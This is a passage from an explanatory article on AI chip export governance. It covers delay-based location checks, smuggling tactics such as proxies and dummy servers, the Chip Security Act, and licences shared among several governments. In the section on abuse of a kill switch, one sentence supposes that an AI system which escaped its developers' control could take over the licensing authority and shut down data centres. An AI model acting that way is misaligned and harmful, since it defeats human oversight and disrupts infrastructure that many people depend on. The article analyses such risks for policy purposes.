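An authority could have the power to locate a chip, learn what it computes, or disable it. A chip's location reveals little about its owner's business. Knowing what it computes could expose trade or military secrets, and disabling it would shut down whatever depends on the chip, such as a bank's fraud checks.

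The technology for each power is at a different stage. Ansari considers software that locates chips achievable in the near term. Cloud companies can already tell roughly what their customers' chips are doing. Classifiers that use signs such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Proving to an outsider exactly what a large group of chips computed still requires research, as does disabling chips remotely. Ansari also considers remote disabling politically speculative because many countries would object.

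### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and that an attacker can fake them. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. As in remote attestation, the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. The reply can't outrun light, which travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. The signal has to make the journey twice, so:

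greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has bought some chips, and there is a landmark about 300 kilometres away in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen in China, though it doesn't prove that the chips are in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, so an owner with a chain of radio links could in theory extend the 1,000 kilometres to 1,500, which is still well short of Shenzhen.

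Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried this on rented chips. In one test, they measured the delay between a machine in Sofia and 30 servers around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the measurements couldn't rule out Reykjavik. For a B200, an Nvidia AI chip, they used 169 measuring points from the public RIPE Atlas network. After discarding one physically impossible result, they placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed site and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest measuring point received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds.

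The owners of those machines weren't trying to hide them. Alpay and Alpay call delay "one-sided evidence", because a dishonest owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far. A roundabout cable route or a busy network can also slow the reply, and every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius.

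A smuggler might set up a proxy, a second computer near the landmark, to answer for a chip in another country. If only the chip has the private key, the proxy must forward the nonce and wait for the signature, so its reply will be late. The trick works if the smuggler can copy the key out of the chip.

The customers in Alpay and Alpay's study had no access to such a key. The researchers proposed identifying each chip by tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory, which a proxy couldn't reproduce. This defence seems incomplete, because measuring a full set of those timings on a B200 took about 2.5 seconds. A proxy could therefore answer the location messages itself within milliseconds and pass on the real chip's timings later.

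A missing reply is even less informative than a slow one, because the chip may be broken, switched off, behind a firewall, still in its box, or in a smuggler's data centre with no outside connection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that delay checks provide little information during shipping and storage. This gap is serious because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

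Inspectors can still have reason to investigate when a chip stops reporting. But if a million exported chips were in use and 1 percent were out of contact for innocent reasons at any given time (both figures are invented), inspectors would have 10,000 cases to follow up.

Inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, fitted with labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. The methods complement each other because a dummy server can't sign a nonce, and an inspector can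 find a working chip that has stopped replying.

Even a perfect location check doesn't reveal who is using the chip. A critic in Tech Policy Press writes that a processor in Singapore could be running cloud services for a US company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A company can rent such a chip over the internet without moving it. Finding out who is renting it requires checking the cloud provider's customers.

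### US tracking rules in December 2026

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, tracking software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it will require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use it. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. It verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department.

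This arrangement has Nvidia run the remote end of the connection, while the US government checks its work. Nvidia knows its chips best, but it also makes money from the customers it has to police. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a government-certified third party run the landmarks and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

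The Chip Security Act would require by law that AI chips be tracked. Eight members from both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.

Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package with minimal changes. The final text wasn't yet public, and Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

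*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's March text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site, so the bill wouldn't necessarily require delay checks.

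Within the same year, the department would have to issue a rule on failed checks. If the mechanism still couldn't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had stayed out of a forbidden country, the company would have to report it, though a missing reply wouldn't count as proof of smuggling.

According to Infobae, the act would let the authorities locate a diverted chip but not disable it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that an earlier draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and put off more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. Under the March text, the department could take two years to assess stronger mechanisms and then up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026 with those deadlines, such requirements might not arrive until the end of 2030.

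Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, cosponsors the bill but wants to go further. He told Reuters before the bill was introduced that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he plans to propose a licence requirement in the new year, under which each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

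The authorities' power over a chip would depend on how often it has to check its licence. If it checks only once, when it first connects, the authorities can keep a smuggled chip from starting work but can't stop one that is already running. If licences expire, they could also stop a running chip by not renewing its licence.

### Smuggling and enforceable agreements

Supporters of tracking argue that current export controls are failing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

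Infobae reports that in October 2026 Nvidia said the chip diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with China's existing capacity. Epoch AI's evidence makes that hard to accept. Even the diverted chips for which there is direct evidence have about a quarter as much computing power as the chips China bought legally or made itself.

Tracking chips costs little compared with the value of the chips being smuggled. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Ansari cites an estimate that tracking would cost less than 1 million dollars over several years, using a few dozen landmarks. Transformer gives a higher estimate of 2.5 to 12.5 million dollars a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about 25,000 dollars each per year.

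Supporters also have a longer-term reason to build these systems. If countries agree to limit the training of dangerous AI models, each will want evidence that the others are complying. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls offer a chance to test methods that could later provide that evidence.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent violations as well as detect them. It would stop any training run above an agreed amount of computing, and would combine export controls and a global chip registry with expiring licences and computing limits built into the chips. The paper argues that preventing a dangerous model from being trained is safer than trying to control it afterward, but acknowledges that the necessary political will and technology don't yet exist.

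*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks would be unnecessary if the guarantee processors on chips were strong enough, because the rules would be enforced wherever the chip was. An agreement might then need less information about where the chips are, but it would depend much more on whoever sets the rules.

### Objections from the chip industry and China

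In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked Congress for a full technical review before passing a law.

Nvidia's statements have weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. Foster says the company's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though never in writing. MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia to confirm his account, but it didn't respond. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already work on H100 chips. Since then, Nvidia has announced that it will require some customers to use its own tracking software.

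The complaint that tracking is untested is stronger. A tool that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers, and nobody has shown that delay checks can withstand determined cheating across hundreds of thousands of chips. Even CSET, which considers delay checks the most practical option when combined with inspections, warns that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government decides whether to mandate one. The bill would allow this, since it permits a range of mechanisms.

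Estimates of how long deployment would take also vary. Transformer cites an estimate of six months, Avellar and Grunewald expect about a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years.

China's objection is about control. According to Transformer, the tracking bill appears to have increased Chinese officials' concerns, and in 2025 they questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or hidden backdoors, and argued that building either into a processor was a bad idea.

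Neither the bill nor a delay check requires a kill switch, so Nvidia's statement isn't an argument against tracking. But the concern has some basis, because an importing country can't easily verify that a chip's signing key has no other use, and a later firmware update might add a licence check to a chip sold with only a location check. Foster's plans would also give Chinese officials a reason to see tracking as the first step toward remote shutdown.

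The policy could fail if distrust drives customers to other suppliers. Transformer suggests that mandatory tracking could make Huawei, a Chinese competitor, more attractive to foreign governments, although in 2025 its chips were far behind Nvidia's in quality and scale. A switch that could disable imported chips would give those governments a much stronger reason to change suppliers than a system that only located the chips.

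The switch could also be abused. A hacker, or an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, could take over the licensing authority and shut down data centres in many countries at once. The government in charge could refuse licences during a trade dispute or cut off a university whose research it disliked. Ansari relays warnings that established AI companies might influence the licensing authority to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could use such controls for repression.

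### Sharing the power to disable chips

One reply is to ensure no government can use the switch alone. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to require approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. The same method that requires several keyholders to sign a command could require several governments, each holding one key, to sign each licence.

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Governments that can keep a chip running together | Governments that can stop it by refusing together |
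|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five governments had to sign the licence, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, each government could keep its own chips running and the licence would restrain none of them. Requiring three of the five signatures avoids both problems, unless three of the governments are close allies that always vote together.

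An agreement between only the United States and China would have no middle option between requiring one signature for a chip licence and requiring two. If one were enough, each country could license its own chips, but if both were needed, either could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. They might accept a two-signature rule if both depended equally on licensed chips, because a refusal would invite retaliation. But if China relied mainly on its own unlicensed chips, it could shut down American data centres with little harm to itself.

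Nobody has built a working system for shared control of training runs. Ansari rates the idea as speculative and notes that designers still have to decide who would hold the keys and what would happen if a government failed to respond. A promise to approve every legitimate request wouldn't solve the problem, because a government could break it just by doing nothing.

Publishing the hardware's design could address some concerns about hidden controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats international trust in the hardware as a prerequisite for using it this way. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that anyone can inspect the logic that enforces the rules.

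But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. An importing country could take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design. If 1 percent of the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. If the factory had altered every chip, a sample of one would be enough. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, which could be very small on a chip with billions of transistors.

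Licences can also be designed to reveal little. With Petrie's licensing circuits, the authority doesn't need to know a chip's location or receive any data from the computation, though it can infer roughly how much the owner's chips are used from how often the owner requests renewals.

Greater privacy would make abuse harder but also weaken enforcement. An authority that didn't know who was requesting a licence couldn't single out a university it disliked or a company that was violating an agreement, so it would have to license everyone or no one. A better arrangement might identify the chip's owner but keep the computation secret, and require several governments to approve a refusal. But refusal is the default when licences expire, so the governments that wanted the chip to keep running would also need enough keys to renew its licence.

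Countries could also agree to inspections and location checks without giving anyone the power to disable chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, works this way. Ansari notes that it operates with the consent of member states and can't shut down a nuclear facility remotely. If inspectors found a violation of an AI agreement, other countries could stop selling chips to the violator or impose sanctions.

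Stopping chip sales to a violator would work much more slowly than refusing a licence, since the violator could go on using the chips it already had, perhaps long enough to finish training a dangerous model. But governments may accept it much sooner, because a false accusation or a stolen key wouldn't shut down their data centres. It also doesn't depend on the research that remote disabling still needs. Its main weakness is that the threat works only while the violator needs to buy chips, and China is trying to make its own.
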